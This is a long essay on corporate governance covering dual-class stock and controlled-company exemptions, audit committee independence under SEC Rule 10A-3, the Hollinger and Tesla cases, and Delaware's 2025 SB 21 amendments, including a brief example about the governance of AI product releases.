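The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argue in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017) that even someone who favors a dual-class structure at the IPO should not want it to last forever. A founder who had special insight at 30 may have lost it by 60, as markets and technology change, and control may pass to heirs who never had it.

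Shareholders also can't count on the founder to give up control once it does more harm than good. Suppose that ending it would raise the company's value by $1 billion. A founder with 12% of the equity would gain $120 million. If control is worth $200 million to the founder in pay, status and influence, the founder will keep it, and the other shareholders will miss out on $880 million. The founder would agree to give up control only if the company's gain were more than eight times what control is worth to the founder. Bebchuk and Kastiel therefore want dual-class structures to expire unless public shareholders vote to extend them, an arrangement known as a sunset.

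*The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (2019) is about the size of the founder's stake. Bebchuk and Kastiel argue that the expected costs of control rise as the stake falls, and that they rise faster and faster. The reasoning comes down to one inequality. Let the founder own a fraction *x* of the equity, and let some decision cost the company *L* while giving the founder a private benefit *B*. The founder comes out ahead when

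*B* > *xL*.

So for every dollar of private benefit, the founder can gain from a decision that destroys up to 1/*x* dollars of the company's value:

| Founder's share of equity | Largest loss worth causing for $1 of private benefit |
|---|---|
| 50% | $2 |
| 25% | $4 |
| 12% | $8.33 |
| 5% | $20 |
| 2% | $50 |

The amount of company money a founder can spend on private benefits at a personal cost of $1 rises by only 50 cents when the founder's stake falls from 50% to 40%, but by more than $41 when it falls from 12% to 2%. A founder with ten-vote shares needs more than 1/11 of the equity to keep a majority of the votes, which keeps this amount below $11. With twenty-vote shares, the founder needs more than 1/21, and the limit is $21. The Rigas family owned an eighth of Adelphia's equity, so a $12.8 million golf course cost them about $1.6 million as shareholders, and they gained from building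 it if they valued it at more than that.

The inequality shows which actions a founder could gain from, but not how often the opportunity arises. In a company worth $1 trillion, a decision that destroys 1% of the value costs a founder with a 12% stake about $1.2 billion, and very few perks are worth that much. The private benefits that could matter are larger and vaguer, such as running the biggest company in the industry, beating a rival or having political influence. They are also hard to distinguish from a founder's vision for the company. A founder who spends $50 billion to be first with a new technology may be serving the shareholders, personal ambition or both, and outsiders may not be able to tell which.

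The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Goshen and Hamdani are most persuasive about young companies whose founders still own a lot of the equity, and Bebchuk and Kastiel about old companies whose founders have sold most of theirs. The exchanges' exemption treats both kinds of company the same, because it has no time limit and no minimum equity stake. Cascade's 2003 proposal would have dealt with the shrinking stake, but it would also have denied the exemption to every company whose founder held less than half of the equity, including young companies of the kind Goshen and Hamdani have in mind.

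### Control for the sake of a mission

Some controllers say they want control so they can put something else ahead of profit. Newspaper families have long used dual-class shares to protect their editors from shareholders who would rather cut the newsroom. An AI developer could similarly argue that a controller who can't be voted out is free to test a system for another six months, even though the delay may mean losing a great deal of revenue.

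A small equity stake may be an advantage here. In the inequality above, a low *x* is a danger because the founder bears little of the company's losses. But someone with a low *x* also gets little of the profit from cutting corners. The special share that Anthropic planned, with 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no economic rights, is the extreme case. Such a share gives its holder no financial reason to release a system early or to avoid wasting the investors' money.

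Investors can consent to a mission if the company tells them that it will sometimes give up profit and they buy at a price that takes this into account. They then have no grounds for complaint when it does. But the controller can use their votes to pursue any aim, and that aim may change. A founder with 60% of the votes can promise caution at the IPO, lose interest five years later and still control the company. Unless the charter or a contract makes the mission binding, nobody can enforce the promise for which public shareholders accepted a lower return.

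A company also doesn't obviously need the exemption to protect its mission. Cascade Investment pointed out in 2003 that the New York Times Company and the Washington Post Company had already adopted reforms that met the NYSE's proposed standards, while the families kept voting control. Those votes were enough to protect the papers from a takeover or a shareholder revolt. The families evidently could accept a majority of independent directors, since they could replace them if necessary.

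### People who never bought shares

A more basic limit is that investor consent covers only investors. Suppose releasing a product early would earn a company $1 billion but cause $3 billion of expected harm to other people, for which the company would pay $500 million in damages. The company would gain $500 million, and the founder's 12% stake would gain $60 million. The people harmed would bear the remaining $2.5 billion in losses. Unlike the investors, they were not told of the risk in a prospectus or compensated for it by a lower share price.

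Investors' consent may justify letting a founder risk the shareholders' money, because the shareholders agreed to the risk and set a price for it, but it can't justify letting the founder decide alone how much risk everyone else should bear. If a company's AI system could do serious damage outside the company, investors' acceptance of the founder's control is not a reason to leave the safety decision to the founder.

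This doesn't show that the exchanges should abolish the exemption, because the ordinary independence rule wasn't designed to protect outsiders either. In the example, the public shareholders gain $440 million from the early release. Directors who were fully independent of the founder and loyal to those shareholders might well approve it, and a founder with a sincere mission might be the only person to object.

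The Securities Exchange Act requires exchange rules to protect "investors and the public interest". In 2003, the SEC justified requiring a majority of independent directors by saying it would make boards more likely to make decisions in shareholders' best interests. A safety committee with a duty to people outside the company would need a different justification, and its members would need to be independent of both the founder and the public shareholders' interest in profit.

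## Why the audit committee must still be independent

Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires every member of the audit committee to be independent, so the exchanges could not exempt controlled companies from that rule. Congress allowed the SEC to excuse particular relationships between a member and the company, but it made no exception for controlled companies.

A controlled company can't avoid the independence requirement by having no audit committee, because the whole board then counts as the committee and every director has to be independent.

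### Fees and affiliation

The SEC's *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* (2003), which adopted Rule 10A-3, sets two tests for each committee member, one about money and one about control. These apply in addition to the exchange's ordinary independence tests.

An audit committee member may not accept any consulting, advisory or other compensatory fee from the company or its subsidiaries, apart from pay for serving as a director. There is no minimum, so even a $500 consulting fee disqualifies someone. The ban also covers fees paid to the member's spouse, or to a law firm, bank or consultancy that advises the company and where the member is a partner or executive. It doesn't cover bank loans and other ordinary business dealings, or fees that ended before the member joined the committee.

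The fee ban also leaves a gap when a controller owns several businesses, because it covers fees from the listed company and its subsidiaries but not from the controller's other companies. According to Minton's *Summary of Comments* (2003), an SEC lawyer's digest of letters on the draft rule, one commenter asked the SEC to ban fees from any affiliate. The SEC did not make that change in the final rule.

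The other test bars affiliated persons from the committee. Anyone who controls the company is affiliated with it, and so is anyone the company controls or who shares a controller with it. Control means the power to direct the company's management and policies, through votes, a contract or other means. A founder with 60% of the votes fails this test. A parent company's executives also fail, as do any of its directors who are also its employees, so a parent can't put its own finance chief on its subsidiary's audit committee.

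Control depends on the facts, but the SEC added a safe harbor for easy cases. A person who is not an executive officer and owns less than 10% of every class of voting shares doesn't count as controlling the company. A director who owns more is not automatically disqualified, and one with 15% of the shares and no other influence might still qualify after a closer look.

The 10% limit applies to each class of shares separately, which makes it stricter at dual-class companies. In the earlier example of a company with 91 ten-vote shares and 909 one-vote shares, a director who holds ten of the ten-vote shares owns 1% of the equity but 11% of that class, and so falls outside the safe harbor. The safe harbor addresses only whether the director controls the company. A director who owns no shares can still be an affiliated person because of a job with the controller.

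Rule 10A-3 has a narrow exception for directors who sit on the boards of two related companies. A retired banker on a parent's board can join the subsidiary's audit committee if the banker is otherwise independent of both companies and takes only ordinary directors' pay from each. The SEC first proposed this exception for majority-owned subsidiaries whose accounts the parent combines with its own, then widened it to any affiliate. The banker would owe loyalty to both companies, and those duties could conflict when one company bills the other for services.

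### What controllers asked the SEC for

The SEC's draft would also have barred any "designee" of an affiliate from the audit committee. Many commenters objected that a controlling shareholder can elect every director, so all of them might count as designees and nobody could serve. The SEC removed the word and warned only that an affiliate could not get around the rule by appointing an agent it directs.

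This was probably the most important choice in the rule for controlled companies. A founder can pick the members of the audit committee and keep the power to remove them, and the members still qualify as independent as long as they have no forbidden tie and don't take the founder's orders. If the SEC had kept the word and read it broadly, controlled companies would have needed another way to fill those seats, such as a vote of the public shareholders alone.

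News Corporation, the media company led by Rupert Murdoch, wanted a full or partial exemption from the audit committee independence requirement for companies whose majority shareholder also reports to the SEC. According to Minton's summary, it argued that minority shareholders know how much control the majority shareholder has. It also argued that a parent might struggle to prepare its own accounts, which include the subsidiary's, if it disagreed with the subsidiary's independent audit committee.

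The SEC exempted a subsidiary that lists only bonds and similar securities, if its parent is subject to the audit committee rules and either owns at least half of the subsidiary or consolidates its accounts. But the SEC wrote that a subsidiary that lists its own shares must comply, to protect its public shareholders. This is a good answer to News Corporation. Shareholders may know that a parent controls the company without knowing how it uses that control, and they learn much of this from the accounts.

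The NYSE, the law firm Cleary Gottlieb and Duchossois Industries made the more modest request that the SEC let a controller's representative attend a US company's audit committee as a non-voting observer, as it planned to allow at foreign companies. The SEC refused because it intended the exception only to accommodate foreign practices. That does little to explain why an observer would do more harm in the United States. The SEC gives a better reason elsewhere in the release, though not for this refusal, when it describes the committee as a place for auditors to raise concerns candidly, away from management. An auditor may be less candid about a founder's dealings when the founder's representative is in the room.

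### The argument for treating accounts differently

Most of the SEC's reasoning was about managers. They face pressure to meet the market's expectations, and an auditor who thinks of management as its employer may not want to challenge them. Extending this to controllers takes four steps:

1. A controller can see inside the company, while public shareholders depend on what it publishes.
2. The controller may gain from misleading accounts, for example because they hide payments to another business that the controller owns.
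3. An outside auditor can check the accounts but may be reluctant to challenge someone who can dismiss it.
4. Public shareholders therefore need somebody without ties to the controller to hire and supervise the auditor.

The second step applies even to a parent company with no wedge. Suppose a parent owns 80% of a subsidiary and wants to buy the other 20%, which is worth $2 billion. If the accounts understate the subsidiary's value by 10%, and the price reflects this, the parent saves $200 million. A founder who is selling has the opposite motive. If the accounts overstate the company's value by 10%, and the price reflects this, buyers overpay the founder by $50 million for shares worth $500 million.

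Controllers also have reasons to want honest accounts, since investors pay more for shares they can value with confidence. But investors can't easily tell which controllers are honest, and an independent audit committee places little burden on an honest one. The founder keeps every vote and can still pursue a plan that everyone else thinks is foolish. The committee can insist that the company report any resulting loss correctly, but Rule 10A-3 gives it no power to stop the plan. Goshen and Hamdani's argument for protecting a founder's vision therefore gives little reason to exempt the audit committee from the independence requirement.

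The case for the rest of the exemption also depends on reliable accounts, because investors can't demand a suitable discount for a founder's control if the accounts are false.

### Why the same reasoning stops short of pay and nominations

A founder who chooses the committee that sets the founder's pay also has a conflict of interest. To the extent that the exchanges addressed this, Nasdaq did so by appealing to the rights that come with ownership. On this view, the majority can decide how to run the company but not what the other shareholders learn about it.

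The NYSE had little choice but to require independent audit committees at controlled companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which President Bush signed on July 30, 2002, shortly before the exchange filed its proposal, required them but left the rules for pay and nominating committees to the exchanges.

A better reason for the distinction is that pay and nominations are easier to see. A company must publish the names of its board candidates and the pay of its top executives, while false accounts work only if nobody notices. This is fairly convincing for nominations, because a controller would win the election whichever committee chose the candidates. It is less convincing for pay, because disclosing that the founder took $100 million doesn't get any of the money back for public shareholders.

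A founder can also easily switch between taking money as pay and taking it through other dealings with the company. Suppose a founder wants $20 million a year from a controlled company. If the company pays it as salary, the stock exchange doesn't require an independent committee to approve it. If it pays the same amount to a management firm that the founder owns, the payment needs an independent review.

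### What the rule secures and what it leaves alone

Rule 10A-3 gives the audit committee a good deal of power over the auditor and its own budget. Some commenters wanted a limit on what the committee could spend, but the SEC declined to set one and made companies pay the committee's ordinary running costs as well. The rule does much less about the members' relationship with the controller:

| Question | Position under Rule 10A-3 |
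|---|---|
| Who hires, pays and dismisses the auditor? | The committee |
| Who decides how much to spend on its advisers? | The committee |
| Can a member take consulting fees from the company? | No |
| Can a member take them from the controller's other businesses? | The fee test doesn't forbid it |
| Who elects and removes the members as directors? | Whoever has the votes |
| Must the members hire advisers or ask for evidence? | No |

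The rule doesn't override a law or charter that gives shareholders, rather than the committee, the final vote on hiring or dismissing the auditor. Any recommendation to shareholders must come from the committee, but a controller with most of the votes could presumably reject it.

### Hollinger International

Conrad Black controlled Hollinger International, a newspaper publisher whose papers included the *Chicago Sun-Times* and Britain's *Daily Telegraph*. The company's audit committee approved nearly everything he asked for. *Report of Investigation* (2004), by a special committee of Hollinger's board, describes how Black and his deputy, David Radler, took money out of the company.

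Black and Radler held about 80% of a private company called Ravelston. In 2002 Ravelston owned 78% of a holding company, Hollinger Inc., which had 30% of Hollinger International's equity but 73% of its votes because it held shares with ten votes each. Multiplying these stakes gives Black and Radler about 19% of Hollinger International's equity. When Hollinger International paid Ravelston an extra dollar, they lost about 19 cents as shareholders and gained about 80 cents as Ravelston's owners.

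Ravelston supplied Hollinger's senior executives and charged an annual management fee, which the audit committee had to approve:

| Year | Management fee | Share of Hollinger's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | $8.5 million | 0.5% |
| 1997 | $26.5 million | 1.2% |
| 1998 | $32.0 million | 1.5% |
| 1999 | $40.3 million | 1.9% |
| 2000 | $38.0 million | 1.8% |
| 2001 | $30.7 million | 2.7% |

The committee's review consisted mainly of a short annual meeting between Radler and one member, James Thompson, a former governor of Illinois. The special committee found that the audit committee never asked what Ravelston's services cost or what similar executives earned elsewhere, and never hired its own advisers. In late 2000 Hollinger sold about half of its business to CanWest, a Canadian media company, and CanWest agreed to pay Ravelston $3.9 million a year to manage the papers it had bought. Hollinger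 then paid Ravelston nearly eight times as much to manage a business of about the same size. The audit committee knew both figures, but the special committee found no record that anyone asked about the difference.

The CanWest sale also brought large payments to insiders. A buyer of newspapers often wants the seller to promise not to start a rival, and Black's group used such promises to direct part of the sale money to themselves. In September 2000 Radler falsely told the audit committee that CanWest had insisted on specific payments to the executives. In a 55-minute meeting, the committee approved about $52 million in payments, of which $32 million went to Black, Radler and two colleagues. The other $20 million was for Ravelston, supposedly for giving up some of its rights under its management contract.

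Eight months later Mark Kipnis, Hollinger's in-house lawyer, sent the directors a memo saying they had "inadvertently" received wrong information. The $20 million would now pay Ravelston for promising not to compete, although four of its five senior people had already been paid for the same promise. The audit committee approved the payments again in a 20-minute call.

Black's group didn't tell the committee about another $32 million of payments linked to sales of US papers. Careful questioning about the proposals it did see would not necessarily have exposed these payments. Thompson rejected the criticism, saying that insiders had repeatedly lied to the audit committee or withheld information from it, according to The New York Sun's *Black Accused of Running a ‘Corporate Kleptocracy’*. The special committee agreed that they had, but put more of the blame on the members' own lack of effort.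 Kipnis told investigators that nobody needed to slip anything past the committee because it routinely approved everything, according to Investment Executive's *Lord Black’s board* (2004).

The committee got most of its information from people who depended on Black. Kipnis was the audit committee's secretary, according to the Justice Department, while Black and Radler controlled his job and pay. Neither the auditor, KPMG, nor the outside law firm warned the members about the fees. Rule 10A-3 now requires companies to fund separate advisers for the audit committee, but the committee can still rely on the controller's staff.

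These events took place before companies had to comply with Rule 10A-3 in 2004, so they don't directly test the rule, but its main additions would probably not have been enough. The special committee found that none of the three audit committee members had profited improperly from their positions. Its main complaint was that they didn't use the powers they had, and it thought Black's voting control was part of the reason. The directors saw Hollinger as Black's company and understood that he would remove anyone who seriously resisted him.

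### How the payments came to light

The challenge came from outside the board in 2003, when large public shareholders filed a Schedule 13D in which they questioned several of Hollinger's dealings. Richard Burt, a member of the audit committee, then pushed for a special committee with strong powers, and Thompson supported the idea. Hollinger had disclosed some of the payments, but the SEC said its filings from at least 1999 to 2001 contained misstatements and omissions about transfers to insiders.

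The special committee had three directors and its own lawyers, led by Richard Breeden, a former SEC chairman. They interviewed more than 60 witnesses and reviewed nearly 750,000 pages of documents. By August 2004 they had recovered more than $42 million and ended the fees of over $2 million a month that Hollinger had been paying Ravelston. Replacing Ravelston's services cost Hollinger less than $4 million a year.

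The special committee put the total taken by Black, Radler and their associates at more than $400 million over seven years, or about 95% of Hollinger's adjusted net income. The committee was suing them for $1.25 billion at the time, so its report is partly a plaintiff's argument. Criminal courts upheld some of its allegations. Radler pleaded guilty to fraud in 2005, and a jury convicted Black of fraud and obstruction of justice in 2007. An appeals court later overturned two of Black's three fraud convictions, and President Trump pardoned him in 2019.

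Black still had most of the votes while the special committee was at work. In early 2004 he used them to change the bylaws so that the board could do little of importance without his agreement. In *Hollinger International v. Black* (2004), the Delaware judge Leo Strine struck down the changes and found that Black had "persistently and seriously" breached his duties to the company.

In January 2004, the SEC obtained a federal court order that further protected the investigation. Breeden would take over as a court-appointed monitor if a change of control or anything else weakened the special committee's authority. Rule 10A-3 gives an ordinary audit committee no such protection if the controller decides to replace its members.

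## Independence from management and independence from the controller

The members of Hollinger's audit committee deferred to Conrad Black even though they had not profited improperly themselves. Whether such directors count as independent depends on whom they need to be independent of. Stock exchanges mainly look at a director's ties to the company and its managers. Delaware judges look at a director's ties to whoever stands to gain from a particular decision, which at a controlled company is often the controller.

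### One investor under three tests

Suppose a venture investor has backed one founder's companies for twenty years. The founder is the chief executive of a listed company worth $50 billion and holds 60% of its votes. The investor sits on the company's board, owns 2% of its shares (worth $1 billion), and takes no fees.

The exchanges combine a list of fixed disqualifications with a judgment by the board. A director isn't independent if they worked for the company in the past three years, or received more than $120,000 from it, excluding directors' fees, in any twelve months of that period. The board must also consider ties that the list doesn't cover. On the NYSE, it must find that the director has no material relationship with the company, commercial, legal, charitable or otherwise. On Nasdaq, it must rule out any relationship that it thinks would interfere with the director's independent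 judgment.

The investor has none of the listed ties, and the shares are no obstacle. The NYSE explains in its commentary that its concern is independence from management, so it doesn't treat even a large shareholding as a bar on its own. This makes sense at a company with scattered owners, where a director with $1 billion at stake has good reason to challenge a hired chief executive, but less so when the director got rich by backing the chief executive. The board could still find that twenty years of joint investments compromise the investor's independence, especially under Nasdaq's wording, but the rules don't require it to.

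Audit committee members must also comply with Rule 10A-3's bans on fees and affiliated persons. The investor takes no fees, and a 2% stake is well within the safe harbor for small holders unless it is concentrated in a high-vote class, so the investor could probably chair the audit committee.

A Delaware judge would not give one answer that covers everything the investor does. Under the state's case law, a director lacks independence when so "beholden" to an interested person that the director can't exercise real discretion. Friendship, past profits and the hope of future ones can all count, and the answer can change from one decision to the next. Suppose the investor also owns 10% of a private company that the founder controls, and expects to make $200 million from an invitation to invest in the founder's next one:

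| Decision for the board | Effect on the investor | Likely view of a Delaware judge |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a factory from a stranger | Loses 2% of any overpayment | Independent |
| Awarding the founder $1 billion in shares | Loses $20 million, but refusing could cost the $200 million invitation | Doubtful |
| Buying the founder's private company for $1 billion too much | Loses $20 million and gains $100 million | Not independent |
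| Releasing an AI system before testing is finished | Gains or loses along with other shareholders | The question would rarely arise |

Delaware's test is much better than the exchanges' at identifying the conflicts over pay and the private company, but it does little about the AI release. Judges examine a director's independence mostly when an insider has an interest that other shareholders don't share, and a founder who releases a system early usually profits as other shareholders do, through the share price. A judge probably wouldn't ask whether the investor was free to say no unless shareholders later sued over the damage.

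### Tesla's directors and Elon Musk

In January 2018 Tesla's board granted Musk stock options worth up to $55.8 billion. They came in twelve blocks, each covering 1% of the company's shares. To earn each block, Musk had to add another $50 billion to Tesla's market value and meet a revenue or profit target. A shareholder, Richard Tornetta, sued on Tesla's behalf. In *Tornetta v. Musk*, McCormick (2024), the head of Delaware's Court of Chancery, canceled the grant after a five-day trial.

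Tesla had nine directors. Musk and his brother Kimbal did not vote on the grant, and a third director, Steve Jurvetson, was on leave. McCormick examined how the other six were connected to Musk:

| Director | Main ties to Musk | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Antonio Gracias, pay committee | Over $1 billion invested in Musk's companies; close friend | Not independent |
| Ira Ehrenpreis, chair of pay committee | At least $75 million in Musk's companies besides Tesla; 15-year relationship | Beholden in this decision |
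| Robyn Denholm, pay committee | Most of her wealth came from Tesla directors' pay | No personal ties, but acted as if beholden |
| Brad Buss, pay committee | About 44% of his wealth came from Musk's companies | No personal ties, but acted as if beholden |
| James Murdoch | Longtime friend; family vacations together | Not independent |
| Linda Johnson Rice | None that mattered | No compromising ties |

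Gracias closely resembles the invented investor. His private-equity firm first invested in Tesla in 2005, at Musk's invitation, and he agreed that investing in Musk's companies had brought him "dynastic or generational wealth". The two men's families vacationed together. Gracias once lent Musk $1 million and couldn't remember whether he had charged interest. McCormick held that either the business ties or the friendship alone would have been enough to show that Gracias was not independent.

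Yet Gracias had signed Tesla's letter to shareholders about the grant as "Lead Independent Director", and the proxy statement described all four members of the pay committee as independent. Shareholders then approved the grant with 73% of the votes cast, excluding the Musk brothers' shares. If that vote had been fully informed, Tornetta would have had to prove that the grant was unfair. McCormick found that it was not, because the proxy statement omitted the directors' ties and parts of the process, so the directors had to prove that the grant was fair.

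Denholm and Buss are harder cases. Denholm had no apparent personal relationship with Musk outside the board, but she later made $280 million by selling some of the options she had received as a director, and called the sale "life-changing". McCormick said ordinary directors' pay doesn't compromise independence, though outsized pay can. Tornetta didn't argue that Musk had set Denholm's and Buss's pay to win their loyalty, so the finding against them rested largely on how they had handled the grant.

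### Control with 21.9% of the votes

Tesla was not a controlled company under exchange rules, because Musk had only 21.9% of the votes. Delaware law also recognizes control over a single transaction, and McCormick found that Musk had such control over the grant. His shares were part of the reason, because on the court's assumptions about turnout, anyone opposing him in an ordinary shareholder vote would have needed about 71% of the shares not tied to him. McCormick gave more weight to his position as founder, chairman and chief executive, his ties to the directors, and how the board arrived at the grant.

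Musk described the size and structure of the grant he wanted in a phone call with Ehrenpreis in April 2017. The committee considered no other proposal seriously until November, when Musk made what he believed was a smaller request. It was actually worth more than the first, so he reduced it on December 1, and he later described that proposal as "me negotiating against myself". He set the timetable or made late changes before six of the ten meetings at which directors discussed the grant. The committee never compared the grant with chief executives' pay at similar companies. It also never asked Musk to commit a set amount of time to Tesla, although it worried about how much time he spent on his other businesses.

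The people closest to Musk did most of the work. Ehrenpreis and Gracias led for the committee, while Denholm and Buss did not have to attend working-group meetings. Tesla's general counsel, Todd Maron, was one of the main go-betweens and had been Musk's divorce lawyer. Ehrenpreis testified that he and Musk "were not on different sides of things". McCormick concluded that the directors had a "controlled mindset", meaning they tried to get Musk what he wanted instead of bargaining with him.

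The directors had a serious defense, which was that Tesla gave Musk about 6% more of the company in return for $600 billion of growth. Tesla did reach every target for market value, and Gracias, who had a great deal of his own money in the company, gained from that growth along with the other shareholders. McCormick answered that Musk already stood to gain more than $10 billion from each $50 billion increase through the shares he owned, that he had no intention of leaving, and that the board never asked whether it needed to pay him more. She seems right about what the committee failed to do, though that doesn't show what Musk would have accepted if the committee had pushed back.

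McCormick's approach has a practical drawback. The trial record included 1,704 exhibits and testimony from dozens of witnesses. A company choosing committee members can list their investments and friendships in advance, but it can't know whether a judge will later decide that the members showed a controlled mindset.

### What the appeal decided

After the trial, Tesla's board formed a special committee to consider reincorporating in Texas and holding another vote on the grant. One of its two members stepped down over possible doubts about his independence, leaving only one member. Shareholders approved the grant again in 2024, but McCormick refused to reverse her decision.

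On December 19, 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court, in *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation*, reinstated the grant and awarded Tornetta nominal damages. It held that cancellation was the wrong remedy. By then Musk had met all the grant's conditions.

The justices did not settle whether Musk had controlled Tesla. They wrote that they had "varying views on the liability determination", according to O'Connell (2025) in the business-law digest *Current Month*. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk's Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025) calls this the narrowest of three ways to resolve the appeal. McCormick's findings therefore remain the most detailed judicial account of the directors, but the higher court neither endorsed nor rejected them.

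### Delaware's 2025 amendments

Delaware's legislature had meanwhile changed the law for most other cases. Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), which became law in March 2025, rewrote section 144 of the state's corporate code. Until then, as Skadden's *New Day, New Rules* (2026) explains, judges had relied entirely on earlier cases to decide whether a director was disinterested.

Under the new Delaware Code provision, a director of a listed company who is not a party to a transaction is presumed to be disinterested if the board has found that the director meets the exchange's independence criteria. To overcome the presumption, a shareholder needs "substantial and particularized facts" showing that the director has a material interest in the transaction or a material relationship with someone who does. A relationship is material if it would reasonably be expected to impair the director's objectivity. The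 definition covers family, financial, professional, employment and "other" relationships, so friendship can still count.

When a transaction involves a controller, the Delaware statute requires the board to apply the exchange's criteria a second time, with the controller in the company's place. Suppose the founder personally pays an outside consultant $300,000 a year, and the consultant joins the board. The consultant has no job or contract with the company, so neither the exchange's fixed disqualifications nor the fee ban in Rule 10A-3 applies. With the founder in the company's place, the $300,000 exceeds the $120,000 limit and the consultant loses the presumption. The Delaware statute is stricter in this case than the federal and exchange tests.

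The venture investor's position is less clear. The investor has never worked for the founder or taken pay from him or her, and profits from an investment are not pay. But on the NYSE the board would now have to find that the investor has no material relationship *with the founder*. That finding is much harder to make after twenty years of shared deals, and a careful board might decline to make it. If the board does make it, a shareholder has to overcome the presumption with specific facts about the relationship.

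The amendments also provide that the fact that an interested person nominated or voted for a director is not by itself evidence that the director is dependent on that person. Delaware courts had long taken much the same view. A stricter approach could leave a controlled company with nobody eligible to serve on a special committee, a problem also raised by the word "designee" in the SEC's draft audit committee rule. Because the amendments say "by itself", a shareholder can still cite the nomination alongside other facts.

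For founders without a majority, the new definition of a controlling stockholder may matter more. Someone with less than half of the votes, and no right to fill most board seats, now counts as one only if they hold at least a third of the votes and have enough managerial authority to match the power of a majority holder. Musk's 21.9% would fall short, however much influence he had over the board. A grant like Tesla's would come under the rules for a company's dealings with its own directors and officers. Approval by disinterested directors would protect it if they knew the material facts and acted in good faith and without gross negligence. A shareholder might still have a case on facts like Tesla's, since McCormick called the original timetable reckless.

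### The first ruling on the presumption

The Court of Chancery first interpreted the presumption on June 15, 2026, in *Ayers v. Foley*. Gibson Dunn's *In a Decision of First Impression* (2026) summarizes the case, which concerned a share grant to William Foley, the founder and chairman of the title insurer Fidelity National Financial. A shareholder sued on the company's behalf. A shareholder who does this must normally ask the board to bring the case first, and can skip that step only by showing that at least half of the directors could not consider the request impartially.

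Vice Chancellor Lori Will held that the presumption applies at this early stage too. The facts against a director must be "significant enough to evidence a disabling conflict", and a shareholder can't meet that standard by accumulating trivial ones. Several directors sat with Foley on the boards of other companies, and some had invested alongside him in professional sports teams. The shareholder had not shown how large the investments were, or that Foley could deprive any of these directors of wealth that mattered to them. Friendship and ordinary business dealings alone were not enough. The court dismissed the claims over Foley's grant but let claims over the directors' own pay proceed against the members of the compensation committee.

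The ruling would not necessarily protect a director like Gracias, whose investments with Musk were worth more than $1 billion. But a shareholder would have difficulty learning enough about such ties in time. The loan and the shared vacations appear in an opinion written after a full trial, while the shareholder in *Ayers* had to give specific facts before being allowed to gather evidence from the directors. SB 21 also narrowed the company records that shareholders can inspect before suing.

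Fidelity's directors had behaved much better than Tesla's. Foley asked for $60 million in shares, and two committees negotiated the grant down to $50 million. One of them, a separate committee for transactions with insiders, hired its own pay and legal advisers. The case therefore doesn't show how the presumption would work for a committee that simply agreed to a founder's request. It also didn't test the clause that puts a controller in the company's place, because the court handled the grant under the rules for directors' own dealings.

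### The constitutional challenge and the case for the law

Thomas Drew Rutledge, a shareholder in the power company Clearway Energy, challenged the amendments soon after they passed. His suit concerned a $117 million asset purchase from Clearway's controlling stockholder. According to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*, Rutledge argued that the law unlawfully limited the Court of Chancery's traditional equitable power to grant relief for unfair conduct and that it eliminated shareholders' existing claims. The law applies to transactions before its passage, except those already in court by February 17, 2025, so it did not govern the Tesla appeal.

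The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments on February 27, 2026, in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*. *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* (2026) recounts that legal scholars had raised the issue of the court's equitable powers during the debate over the bill. They lost the constitutional point. The ruling established that the legislature could make these changes but did not decide whether they were a good idea.

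Supporters' main argument is predictability. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) traces the concern to rulings such as *In re Match Group*, which exposed more dealings with controllers to the courts' strictest review. If directors can't tell in advance whether a committee will count as independent, a company may abandon a good deal or pay to settle a weak lawsuit. Supporters also worried that companies would follow Tesla out of Delaware and take their franchise taxes with them. The law firm Potter Anderson, which represented the state in the Section 144 case, gives both reasons. The tax argument may explain why the legislature acted, but it has no bearing on whether a director is independent.

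Critics' argument about the evidence is stronger than their constitutional one. The exchanges wrote their criteria to identify directors who are independent of management, which is why the NYSE says it does not count share ownership against them. Delaware now uses the same criteria as the starting point for deciding whether a director is independent of a controller. Applying them as if the controller were the company fixes much of the mismatch when the tie is a job or a consulting fee. It does less about friendship and shared investments, the ties that McCormick found most compromising at Tesla, because the presumption of independence then depends on the board's own view of what is material.

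## Who appoints, renews and removes independent directors

The exchanges' independence tests don't cover who put a director on the board or who can end the appointment. A director with no financial or social tie to a founder may still have joined the board because of the founder and need the founder's votes to stay.

### From nomination to removal

Suppose a founder has 60% of the votes at a company with nine directors. Six are colleagues of the founder, and the other three are independent and make up the audit committee. The company uses the full controlled-company exemption, and all nine directors stand for election every year.

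The founder's influence begins with the list of candidates. Without an independent nominating committee, the founder and the six colleagues can look for people who seem unlikely to make trouble. They would probably never approach an outsider known for challenging controllers, so some compliance comes from selection rather than fear. The founder's votes then decide the election.

The full board decides who sits on each committee. Rule 10A-3 limits who may join the audit committee, but it gives no member a right to stay.

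When a director's term ends, the founder can drop them without giving a reason by leaving their name off the next list of nominees. Bebchuk and Hamdani (2017) point out in *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders* that this is easier than removing a director mid-term, which can require a special shareholder meeting.

A founder who doesn't want to wait can use section 141(k) of the Delaware Code, which lets holders of a majority of the votes remove directors without cause. Delaware judges have struck down limits on this power. VAALCO Energy allowed removal only for cause even though it had no staggered board, and K&L Gates' *Chancery Court Confirms that the Removal of Directors Serving on Unclassified Boards* (2016) describes activist investors' successful challenge to that restriction. In *Frechter v. Zier* (2017), according to the National Law Review, the court rejected a bylaw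 that required two-thirds of the votes to remove a director. Rulings like these help scattered shareholders remove an entrenched board, but they also mean that companies can't use such restrictions to protect an audit committee from a founder with 51% of the votes.

Only shareholders can remove a director from the board, as Mondaq explains in an account of *Kurtz v. Holbrook* (2010). The founder's six allies on the board therefore can't remove the three independent directors, but they can take them off the committee.

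### How quickly a founder could replace the committee

Delaware allows shareholders to act without a meeting by signing a written consent, unless the charter forbids it, and a founder with 60% of the votes needs no other signature. If the three committee members refused to let the company buy a business that the founder owns, the founder could sign a consent the same day removing all three and electing their successors. SEC rules normally require the company to send the other shareholders an information statement at least 20 days before the change takes effect, so replacing the directors would take about three weeks.

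The founder could act even faster through the board. If the bylaws let the board set its own size, the founder's six allies could enlarge it to twelve, appoint three new independent directors and give them the audit committee's seats. The old committee members would remain directors but have no committee seats. This could take an afternoon once the founder had found three willing people who passed the independence tests.

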